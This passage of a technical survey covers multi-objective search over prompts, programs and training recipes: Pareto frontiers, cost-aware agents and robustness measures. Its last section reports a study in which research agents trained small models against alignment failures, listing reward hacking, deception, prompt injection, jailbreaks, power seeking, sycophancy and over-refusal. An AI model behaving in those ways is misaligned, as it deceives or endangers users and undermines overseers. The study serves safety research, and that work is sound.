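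A language model reads a record of how the chosen prompt performed on a few training questions, along with any feedback from the evaluator, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those questions, GEPA tests it on the full selection set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule by changing only that rule, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four tasks. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, from 48.8 to 61.3. A greedy rule, which always builds on the best prompt, raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four prompts raised it by 5.1. On the instruction-following task, the greedy rule ended up 6.5 points below the original prompt. This is good evidence for GEPA's rule, although it comes from one model. The drawback is that GEPA uses most of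 its budget to test prompts so it can choose between them, and learns only from the rest.

A frontier over test cases has a different purpose from a frontier over goals. The frontier over goals is the result of the search, because people might reasonably want recipe A, B or C, depending on what the model is for. A prompt that answers only question 4 isn't useful as a final result, but GEPA keeps R because its approach might be useful in a later prompt. GEPA discards the frontier when the search ends.

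Software can easily blur the distinction between a frontier over examples and one over objectives. GEPA's *candidate selection* page lists both, along with a frontier that combines them and one over every pairing of an example with an objective. With 100 examples and three objectives, the last option tracks the best candidates for each of 300 pairs. Another documentation page, *pareto optimization*, suggests keeping candidates that lead on any example or any objective when people care about both and want as much variety as possible.

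### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google offers AlphaEvolve to cloud customers, and its documentation gives unusually direct advice about multiple goals. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* sets out three formulations, using the example of a shop that wants to keep products in stock without holding too much inventory:

- *A combined score.* The shop maximises w₁ × in-stock rate − w₂ × inventory level.
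- *A constraint.* It maximises the in-stock rate and gives a very low score to any program that exceeds an inventory budget. Repeating the search with several budgets traces out the frontier.
- *Separate metrics.* The evaluator returns both numbers, and AlphaEvolve tracks the frontier itself.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* says that, when given separate metrics, AlphaEvolve keeps both the frontier and the best program for each metric, and draws parents from across the metrics. It still reports progress using one headline score.

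Google Cloud recommends no more than three to five metrics, about as many as a human expert can grasp when reading the results. With more, almost every program is best at something, and the search spends most of its time on parent programs that excel at a trivial or noisy metric. Users with more metrics should combine some, drop some, or use a statistical method to compress them.

Google also warns against treating benchmarks as separate goals. Giving AlphaEvolve individual scores for five benchmarks can make it overfit to some of them, whereas giving it only their sum "generalized better to unseen benchmarks". Google gives no figures for this, but a plausible reason is that combining scores reduces noise. If five scores are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, their average has about 45% as much noise as each score, so a program is less likely to win by luck. GEPA's results don't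 contradict the warning, because GEPA uses scores on single questions only to choose parents and returns the prompt with the best average.

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* suggests starting with a single objective. Anyone combining metrics should first scale them to similar ranges, for example by dividing each by its starting value. They should then add the metrics rather than multiply or divide them, because ratios can swing wildly when the denominator is small. Correctness should be a pass-or-fail requirement.

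A secondary measure can also help when the main score has many ties. If a program plays games, its score could be

matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w below 1.

The second term can never outweigh an extra win, but it lets the search tell a narrow defeat from a hopeless one.

### Whether extra metrics improve the main one

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for multiple metrics in *AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind's original paper. They write that even when only one metric matters, optimising several often improves it. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to differ in structure, and that showing the language model this variety leads it to more original ideas.

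The paper doesn't compare using one metric with using several. It reports experiments that remove or weaken five parts of the system: the evolutionary process, the background information in the prompts, the automatic improvement of prompts, the ability to change a whole file, and the use of large language models.

MEoH minimises both running time and the gap, while EoH minimises only the gap, so comparing them indirectly tests whether a second objective improves the main score. MEoH's gap was smaller on the smaller standard route problems (0.018%, against 0.093% for EoH), but larger on both packing tests and on the 1,000-stop routes. The two systems also choose parents differently, so the second objective may not explain either change. GEPA's experiment supports the idea that variety helps, but its variety comes from test cases rather than extra objectives. It is therefore plausible that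 a second objective helps, and trying one takes little extra work when the evaluator already measures it, but it can't be relied on to improve the main score.

### Why dominance weakens as objectives multiply

Each extra objective is another on which a candidate can lose to a rival and so fail to dominate it. If the objectives are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two objectives, 1 in 4 with three and 1 in 512 with ten.

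The expected number of candidates on the frontier follows from a short argument. Line up n candidates from best to worst on the last of m objectives. Only candidates ahead of the i-th in this line can dominate it, since all those behind it are worse on that objective. The i-th candidate is therefore on the frontier exactly when it is on the frontier of the first i candidates for the other m − 1 objectives. Because the objectives are unrelated, each of those i candidates is equally likely to be on that smaller frontier, so the chance is E(i, m − 1)/i. Adding up these chances gives

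E(n, m) = Σ E(i, m − 1)/i, for i from 1 to n, with E(n, 1) = 1.

For two objectives, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With 100 candidates, the results are:

| Objectives | Expected number on the frontier, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 6 | 59 |
| 10 | 94 |

Even a metric that measures nothing useful can enlarge the frontier. Adding a column of random numbers to two unrelated objectives would increase the frontier from about 5 candidates to about 14, and the extra ones would be there by luck.

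A large frontier also weakens the search. When nearly every candidate is in front 1, NSGA-II's sorting no longer separates good candidates from bad ones, so selection depends almost entirely on crowding distance. This favours unusual candidates, whether or not they are good. Hypervolume still distinguishes between candidates on the frontier, but it takes longer to compute.

Real objectives are usually related, so the formula is only a benchmark. The frontier is smaller if two goals tend to improve together and larger if they conflict. In *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, Obayashi, Kawagoe and colleagues (2026) placed 99 papers on aerodynamic design on a two-dimensional map, with similar papers close together, and looked for promising gaps between them at 441 grid points. They first scored each point on six measures and found that 139 of them, nearly a third of the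 map, were not dominated by any other point. For six unrelated objectives, the formula gives about 164.

That was too many to be useful. The researchers kept four objectives: how strongly a point sits on a boundary between research areas, how new it is, how quickly the subject matter changes around it, and how much nearby literature supports it. They used the other two measures, which concern the map's reliability, only as checks. The frontier shrank to 19 points, far below the 55 that the formula gives for four unrelated objectives. Removing three points with a novelty score of zero left 16.

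Removing measures from the list is reasonable when, as here, they describe confidence in a result rather than its value. Removing goals is riskier. If the recipes' designers dropped safety to get a smaller frontier, the search could again make safety worse without penalty. Turning a goal into a limit also shrinks the frontier but still protects the goal up to the threshold.

### Choosing from the frontier

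Somebody still has to pick a candidate, and one common approach is to look for a *knee point*, beyond which further gains on one objective require much larger losses on another. On accuracy and robustness, B is a knee. Moving from C to B loses half a point of robustness for each point of accuracy gained, while moving from B to A loses 1.33 points. On accuracy and safety, the pattern is reversed. The first move loses 3.75 points of safety for each point of accuracy gained and the second only 1.67, so someone willing to accept the first rate throughout would go all the way to A.

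Another rule picks the candidate closest to the ideal point. After rescaling accuracy and safety so that each runs from 0 to 1 across A, B and C, B is 0.85 from the ideal, and A and C are each 1 away. This rule chooses B, even though B isn't a knee on the same two objectives. Obayashi and colleagues used the rule to identify a balanced compromise among their 16 points, but declined to call it the best because treating equal distances as equally important is a preference.

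People can also state their preferences by comparing examples. For goals that are hard to put into a formula, Google Cloud suggests showing an expert pairs of results, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a logistic regression to the choices. In its simplest form, the model estimates the chance that the expert prefers x to y as

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), with d = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)).

If the fitted weights were 0.3 per point of accuracy and 0.1 per point of safety, d for B against A would be −1.8 + 1.0 = −0.8, and the expert would prefer B about 31% of the time. Designers can then use the weights to score new candidates without the expert. But this simple score is a weighted sum, so it could never rank B first among A, B and C, even if the expert always chose B. Designers can avoid this by adding terms that let the value of safety depend on its level.

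*Interactive methods* ask a person for preferences during the search. The person looks at a few candidates and says what to improve and what they would give up, and the search then concentrates on that part of the frontier. This suits people who learn what they want from seeing results, and it avoids experiments in regions that nobody would choose. However, someone has to be available throughout the search.

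All these methods take more human time as the frontier grows. Finding a favourite by comparing candidates two at a time takes at least 15 comparisons for 16 candidates and 138 for 139. At a minute each, that is 15 minutes for the smaller frontier and more than two hours for the larger. Comparing two trained models may mean reading dozens of their answers, and at ten minutes per comparison the larger frontier would take 23 hours. Grouping similar candidates reduces this time. Obayashi and colleagues sorted their 16 points into four groups and chose one representative of each.

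Working out what to ask a search for can take far longer than choosing among its results. Bäuerle and colleagues observed experts who needed months to do this, so they built an interactive tool for setting up and monitoring experiments. AlphaEvolve itself requires an evaluator that scores every candidate without human help, so its users have to make these judgements between runs.

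## Putting cost and robustness into the search

So far, a recipe's cost has meant the price of using it, but the search that finds the recipe costs money too. If a search costs F dollars and the resulting model costs v dollars per task, the bill for N tasks is

total = F + N × v.

Suppose another $300 of searching would find a recipe that matches B but costs $4 per 1,000 tasks instead of $6. The extra search would pay for itself after 150,000 tasks, so it makes sense for a team that expects a million tasks but not for one that expects 10,000.

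People usually cap the cost of the search, as Karpathy did by limiting training runs to five minutes. They can also cap the cost of using the resulting system, or treat it as a separate objective. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), which tunes the software around a language model, can either look for the frontier of trade-offs between quality and cost or minimise cost while keeping quality above a set minimum.

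A combined score can also include cost, which is the easiest goal to price because it is already measured in money. Per 1,000 tasks, B gives 40 more right answers than C for an extra $2, or 5 cents each. A gives 60 more than B for an extra $4, or about 6.7 cents each. If only accuracy and cost matter, B is the best choice when an extra right answer is worth between 5 and 6.7 cents, C is best below that range, and A is best above it.

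### Accuracy per dollar

In 2024, papers on AI agents mostly reported accuracy alone. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that this made progress impossible to judge, because anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. They compared three published coding agents with some very simple methods on 164 short programming problems. One simple method, "warming", calls GPT-4 again, up to five times and with increasing randomness, whenever its program fails the example tests. The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more.

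They also showed that a search can lower the cost of use. On a task that required finding documents to answer a question, they searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. The resulting prompts cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

Several of the same researchers then built a public leaderboard that reports cost next to accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% but cost about five times as much. More reasoning effort, which costs more, lowered accuracy in most runs. Princeton University's *HAL* website, which hosts the leaderboard, has since paused adding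 new models, so its results are of little use for judging the strongest models of late 2026.

When a benchmark has few tasks, it is hard to tell whether a more expensive agent is more accurate. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's records and drew a frontier of accuracy and cost for each of seven benchmarks. In 27 of the 35 steps from one agent on a frontier to the next more expensive one, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On 48 software bugs, the top agent cost $170.78 and fixed seven more bugs than an agent that cost $34.16, but this lead of 14.6 percentage points was not significant.

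When two agents are tested on the same 48 bugs, a gap smaller than 6 bugs, or 12.5 points, can't be significant at the 5% level. Suppose the agents disagree on m bugs and the same agent is right every time. If they were equally good, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 6. In practice each agent also fixes some bugs that the other misses, and in a simulation the true gap had to be about 21 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

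The leaderboard's costs were also sometimes wrong. It reported $489.29 for one run, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76 from the run's token records, probably because the software counted reused text twice. Another 16 runs used prices from before OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%. A search that optimises cost needs one price list and a check on the token counts, or it may select a candidate because of an accounting error.

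### Searching at a chosen price

Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, used a search system called RoboPhD to build agents for a price chosen in advance. In each round, RoboPhD tests three agents on a small batch of problems. A language model reads their code and results and writes a new agent. The new agent can call any of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose prices per token differ by a factor of about ten. For a batch of n problems, an agent's score is

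S = (100/n) × [Σ qᵢ − max(0, (c − τ)/λ)].

Here qᵢ is the agent's result on problem i, from 0 to 1, c is its average cost per problem, and τ is the target cost. There is no penalty unless c exceeds τ, and then each λ dollars of excess lowers the score as much as one wrong answer. This is the shortfall penalty from the section on limits, applied to money.

With 20 problems, a target of 5 cents per problem and a λ of half a cent, an agent that solves 16 problems at exactly 5 cents each scores 80. One that solves 17 at 5.2 cents each loses 0.4 of an answer and scores 83, so the small overspend is worthwhile. At 6 cents each, it would lose two answers and score 75. In an early run with λ at a third of the target, the final agent overspent by 14%. In the 23 runs with λ at a tenth of the target or less, no final agent exceeded the target.

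Borthwick submitted 17 agents to two public leaderboards. One tests code for data analysis and the other tests searches for scientific papers. These are some of the results as of 20 November 2026:

| Test | Agent | Target cost | Actual cost per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | RoboPhD | $0.127 | $0.054 | 0.873 |
| Code | Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general-purpose agent | – | $0.247 | 0.849 |
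| Code | Button, built by hand | – | $0.028 | 0.836 |
| Code | RoboPhD | $0.080 | $0.012 | 0.809 |
| Code | RoboPhD | $0.003 | $0.002 | 0.737 |
| Papers | RoboPhD | $0.279 | $0.232 | 0.501 |
| Papers | Asta Paper Finder, built by hand | – | $0.355 | 0.433 |
| Papers | RoboPhD | $0.063 | $0.058 | 0.399 |
| Papers | Asta Paper Finder, cheaper version | – | $0.063 | 0.397 |

RoboPhD's agents hold six of the seven places on the code frontier and all five on the paper-search frontier. Each search cost between $34 and $368. The best paper-search agent costs about 12 cents less per query than Asta Paper Finder, so even a $368 search would pay for itself within about 3,000 queries.

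The lead at the top of the paper-search board is large, but some of the other leads are tiny, and a difference of 0.399 to 0.397 on 267 queries could easily be chance. The cost target also worked more as an upper limit than as a way to set the exact cost, since two code searches with the same 8-cent target produced agents that cost 3.7 cents and 1.2 cents.

The formula penalizes only the cost of the agent's own model calls, and the use of other resources grew. On the paper-search test, another model judges each paper from passages that the agent supplies. In an early run the agents supplied more and more text, which raised both their scores and the cost of judging. Borthwick capped the text at 2,500 characters per paper, and the average fell from 1,257 characters to 840 in the next comparable run. There was no penalty for time up to 30 minutes per problem, and one agent made so many slow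 calls that it lost 21 points to timeouts. Borthwick notes that a second penalty of the same form could cover time.

### Short runs and staged evaluation

A fixed short budget per experiment makes a search cheap, but it favours candidates that do well early. Suppose two training recipes have these accuracies:

| Recipe | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 4 hours | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
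| Fast starter | 70% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Slow starter | 62% | 73% | 82% | 88% |

A search with one-hour runs picks the fast starter, although the slow starter ends up 6 points ahead. More one-hour runs would not correct this, because the results accurately measure performance after one hour rather than final performance.

Staged evaluation trains every candidate briefly and gives more training time to those that look promising. In *successive halving*, a search with eight recipes trains all of them for an hour and keeps the best four. It continues those to two hours and keeps two, continues those to four hours and keeps one, and trains the last one for the full eight. This takes 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours of training, compared with 64 for training all eight recipes fully. But a slow starter that scores 62% after an hour is dropped in the first round if four other recipes score higher.

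One remedy is to drop fewer candidates in the first round. Another is Hyperband, which repeats successive halving with different starting budgets, so that some candidates get a long first run. Training a few candidates fully, including some that did badly early on, also helps by showing whether the early ranking holds.

Successive halving can also save money on test items. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed it on 34 agent runs and 48 software bugs, which would have cost $5,399.89 to test in full. The aim was to choose an agent that fit a spending limit and was not significantly less accurate than the best agent within that limit. Successive halving succeeded 80% of the time after spending $353.62, or 6.5% of the full cost. Testing every agent on randomly chosen bugs took $755.98.

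This target is lenient, because a small test finds few significant differences. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the most accurate affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices were on average only 1.4 points less accurate. The replay also assumed that the cost of each test was known beforehand. With that knowledge, successive halving was cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks; without it, it was cheapest on four. On very tight budgets, it could drop an expensive agent without testing it.

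Choosing informative test items can distort the cost estimate. Bugs of medium difficulty best separate strong agents from weak ones, but they cost an average of $2.59 per attempt, compared with $4.38 for the hardest bugs. An idealised method that favoured medium bugs underestimated the cost of the full set by about 20%. A separate random sample of bugs, used only to measure cost, removed nearly all of this error.

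Whole searches can start slowly and still finish well, too. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning problems. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of ideas, took the longest to make its first improvement, about 16 experiments on average. It still finished with the highest average score, and about 30% of its gains came in the second half. Across all the agents' runs, though, those that improved earlier tended to end with better results. Stopping slow searches early is therefore reasonable on average, but here it could have stopped the agent that scored highest.

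### Spending the search budget well

Steps in a search can differ greatly in price, because some prompts are much longer than others and some attempts need retries. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, built a system called CostAda that takes this into account. It keeps several groups of related programs and repeatedly chooses which group to develop. After each step, it gives the group credit:

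credit = [λ × overall gain + (1 − λ) × local gain] / [1 + λ × ln(1 + cost)].

The overall gain is the improvement on the best program found anywhere, and the local gain is the improvement on the best program in the group. The cost is a multiple of a typical step's cost, and λ is the share of the budget already spent. The denominator has a small minimum value. Early in the search, the system mostly rewards a group for improving on its own best program, but as the budget is spent, it gives more weight to new overall records and penalises expensive steps more.

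Suppose two steps each raise both the overall best and the local best by 0.03, but one has the typical cost and the other costs six times as much. Their credits are 0.022 and 0.015 when half the budget is gone, and 0.018 and 0.011 when 90% is gone. The logarithm keeps the penalty mild, so one expensive step does not rule out a promising group. CostAda uses this credit to decide how widely to explore within a group. To choose the next group, it uses a similar credit that counts only overall gains and adds a bonus for groups it has rarely tried.

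Zhang and colleagues also prove that ignoring cost can be very wasteful. If every step in K groups brings the same gain, but steps cost c in one group and κc in the others, a system that considers only gains cannot tell the groups apart. In the worst case, with a large budget, it achieves at most 1/K + 1/κ of the best possible total gain. With five groups and a tenfold difference in cost, this bound is 30%.

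The team tested CostAda on eight problems, mostly in geometry, with a budget of $1 per run for the model GLM-5 and $5 for GPT-5.4. Compared with two recent systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, it had the best average result in all 16 combinations of problem and model. In 13 of them, it matched the better of the other two systems' final results with half the budget or less. Removing the cost adjustment made progress over the course of the budget worse in all six settings tested, though only slightly in one.

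Each average comes from only three runs. CostAda's budget covers language-model calls but not the computer time for running candidates. That suits geometry programs, which presumably take little computer time to test. When each candidate is a neural network that has to be trained, most of the cost may come from the computer time that the budget leaves out.

Spending more on model calls doesn't reliably improve results. In FML-bench, where every agent had the same number of experiments, the correlation between an agent's token use and its final result was −0.005.

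### Measuring robustness

A candidate can be robust to chance, to changed inputs or to deliberate attack, and each takes different tests.

*Robustness to random seeds* means getting similar results when the same recipe runs again with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. *Robustness to changed inputs* is what the altered-input test measured for recipes A to D. *Robustness to attack* means staying accurate when someone looks for the change that does the most harm. For a given set of allowed changes, a model's robust accuracy is the share of items it gets right no matter which of those changes the attacker makes.

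Repeated results then have to become one number. The *mean* treats every run alike, while the *worst case* counts only the lowest result. In between is the *average of the worst fraction*, which people in finance call expected shortfall. Suppose two recipes each run with three seeds:

| Recipe | Results (%) | Mean | Average of the worst two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 82, 82, 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
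| Variable | 90, 88, 71 | 83 | 79.5 | 71 |

The variable recipe has the better mean, but the steady one does better on the other two measures. The steady recipe is safer if the team will train only one model and must use it, while the variable recipe is more attractive if the team can train three and keep the best, provided that a fresh test confirms the 90%. A team can't choose which attacks its model will face, so the worst case is the natural measure of robustness to attacks.

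Three seeds are too few to settle any of this. The variable recipe's results have a standard deviation of about 10 points, which gives its mean a standard error of about 6 points, so its 1-point lead could easily be due to chance. Even if both recipes had a standard deviation of only 2 points, detecting a true 1-point difference with 80% probability would take about 63 runs of each.

A candidate's worst score can only fall or stay the same as people add runs, so they should compare candidates using the same number of runs. If a recipe fails in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Averaging the worst tenth of results takes 50 runs if that tenth is to contain five results.

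The extra work depends on what has to be repeated. Each new seed needs a new training run, so scoring 100 recipes on three seeds takes 300 runs instead of 100. With staged evaluation, a search could run each recipe once and give only the best ten two more seeds, which takes 120 runs. Testing on changed inputs needs no extra training, but adding ten altered versions of each item means the model must produce 11 times as many answers. An attack that refines its change to an input over 20 steps needs at least 20 evaluations of the model per item. Its result is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

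### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. In one numerical version, each item belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong feature and 900 weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each weak feature is 0.1 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

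A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels out. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, they can shift each weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1. These features then look exactly like those of the other class, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1.

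The theorem covers every classifier for this problem. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the problem itself.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* that real image collections do not look like this. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the closest two training images from different classes were about 0.21 apart, while published attacks usually change pixels by at most 0.031. An attacked image therefore remains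 much closer to its original than to any image of another class. If all possible images are separated like this, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate, with or without the attack.

Both results can be true. In the constructed problem the classes overlap, so small changes can make items of one class look almost like items of the other, whereas the photographs are well separated. But the 2020 argument shows only that a good classifier exists, and nobody has a list of all possible images from which to build it. In the paper's experiments, training methods that improved robustness still tended to lower ordinary accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the methods rather than the data. The conflict may therefore be avoidable in principle but still present among all the candidates a search can find, so both robustness and accuracy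 need measuring.

### Research agents on robustness, privacy and fairness

FML-bench shows what automated research can do when one of these qualities is the target. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and made three attempts at each problem. They saw only validation results, and a separate test set provided the final scores. The table converts the average final scores on five of the problems back to their original units:

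| Problem | Measure | Starting point | Best agent | Weakest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist poisoned training data | Accuracy and resistance combined, higher is better | 0.477 | 0.936 | 0.780 |
| Hide which images were used in training | Attacker's advantage over guessing, lower is better | 0.321 | 0.034 | 0.317 |
| Train under a fixed privacy guarantee | Accuracy, higher is better | 0.588 | 0.642 | 0.588 |
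| Predict reoffending fairly | Difference in error rates between groups, lower is better | 0.240 | 0.009 | 0.104 |
| Predict income fairly | Difference in positive predictions between groups, lower is better | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

The poisoning score is the harmonic mean of ordinary accuracy and resistance to five attacks. The best agent's solutions scored 0.936, which is possible only if both are at least 0.88, so they did well on both. The second problem required accuracy to stay within one percentage point of the original, and the fairness problems also required the agents to preserve accuracy. On these problems the starting methods were far from the frontier, and the agents improved one quality without giving up much of the other.

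The fixed privacy guarantee is a harder case. Three of the six agents never beat the starting point, and the best reached only 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks score well above 90%. None of the five problems tests robustness to the small input changes that Tsipras and Yang disagreed about, so the results don't settle that dispute.

The choice of agent mattered a lot on some problems. When the task was to hide the training images, three agents removed most of the attacker's advantage and the other three removed almost none. A version of Karpathy's autoresearch had the best result on both privacy problems. It averaged 0.192 over all 18 problems, almost the same as the much more complex AI Scientist v2, which averaged 0.193.

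Averages can also hide failures. On predicting reoffending, an evolutionary agent called OpenEvolve reduced the difference between groups by an average of 0.156 over three attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.135. Two reductions of about 0.234 and one attempt with no reduction would give those figures. AIDE, an agent that searches a tree of solutions, averaged a reduction of 0.231 with a standard deviation of only 0.005. If OpenEvolve's results did follow that pattern, its successful attempts were as good as AIDE's, but a single run would have had a one-in-three chance of producing no reduction.

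## Two automated searches that scored safety alongside performance

The agents in FML-bench improved privacy and fairness by changing machine-learning code. Two other teams had agents improve how safely a language model behaves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, scored training methods on safety and used general ability as a pass/fail condition. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, combined accuracy, safety and token use into one reward.

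### Anthropic's search for safer training methods

Anthropic published the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026. It covers ten *alignment failures*, which are behaviours that a model's developers don't want. For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model. The last column gives the winning method's score.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained | Gap closed (%) |
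|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96 |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | Phi-4-mini | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60 |
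| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26 |

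Four agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent reads the survey and the leaderboard of earlier results, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper before any result exists.
2. A monitoring model checks the code. The method may not use benchmark data or training data from a larger model.
3. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
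4. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and posts the scores where all five agents can see them.

The score combines three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A method that raises a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best sycophancy method, for example, closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its overall score was 26.4%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third. An ordinary average of the three would have been about 36%.

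General ability was a pass-or-fail requirement. The evaluator tested each trained model on 300 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. It disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

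The agents could see which benchmarks counted towards the score, but not the test questions. For each failure, they also had no access to a further *held-out* benchmark that tested the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, this benchmark involved a model that operates software tools. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

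For each failure, Chen and colleagues then took the leading method with the best held-out result and tested it in two more ways. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted. They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The audits are the study's cleanest evidence because nobody used them to choose a method.

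The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the six human methods averaged 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring was also so strict that on three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the gate and scored above zero.

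A later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better because the search can't start without good benchmarks for a failure.

### What the capability gate let through

MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten reported methods. GSM8K scores fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method and by 5 for the social-bias method. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination). A 10-point loss on IFEval means the model breaks at least one instruction on ten more prompts in every hundred.

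All these methods passed because, with 200 items, the two intervals separated only when the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. This is the weakness of comparing intervals described earlier. Chen and colleagues say that their gate rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but drops in all ten comparisons probably aren't. If training had no effect on instruction following, ten independent comparisons would all come out negative about once in 1,000 times. These comparisons were not independent, because they used the same prompts and only five base models. Even counting only one comparison per model, the chance of all five being negative would be 1 in 32.

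In 63% of their methods, the agents tried to protect general ability by adding something to keep the model close to its original state, such as a penalty for drifting or some ordinary training examples. But losing 2 points on IFEval instead of 12 did not raise the score, and on half the failures the winning method lost nearly as much as the gate allowed.

Anthropic's summary says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". That claim is too strong given the IFEval results, though the summary acknowledges that accepted methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured. A larger test of instruction following for just the ten winners would have been an easy improvement.

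### Searching against a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also scored one team of agents on a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, then ran the winning method on the other prompt-injection benchmarks. The method closed 70.9% of the gap on Open Prompt Injection and 69.4% on InjecAgent, the held-out test with software tools. On two other benchmarks that it had not optimised, both from a set called Tensor Trust, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The researchers' conclusion that the method was specific to the surface features of one benchmark goes too far, because it generalised to InjecAgent. However, its score on Open Prompt Injection could not have predicted where it would generalise.

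The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and tested 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers ran each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimised for, the average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner's score rose on one of these benchmarks and fell on the other two.

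These runs also had a gate for over-refusal, which rejected models that refused too many harmless requests. Without it, the search would have favoured the rejected methods, which closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT. The accepted methods closed 28.6% and 43.1%. The worst rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the gate required 58%.

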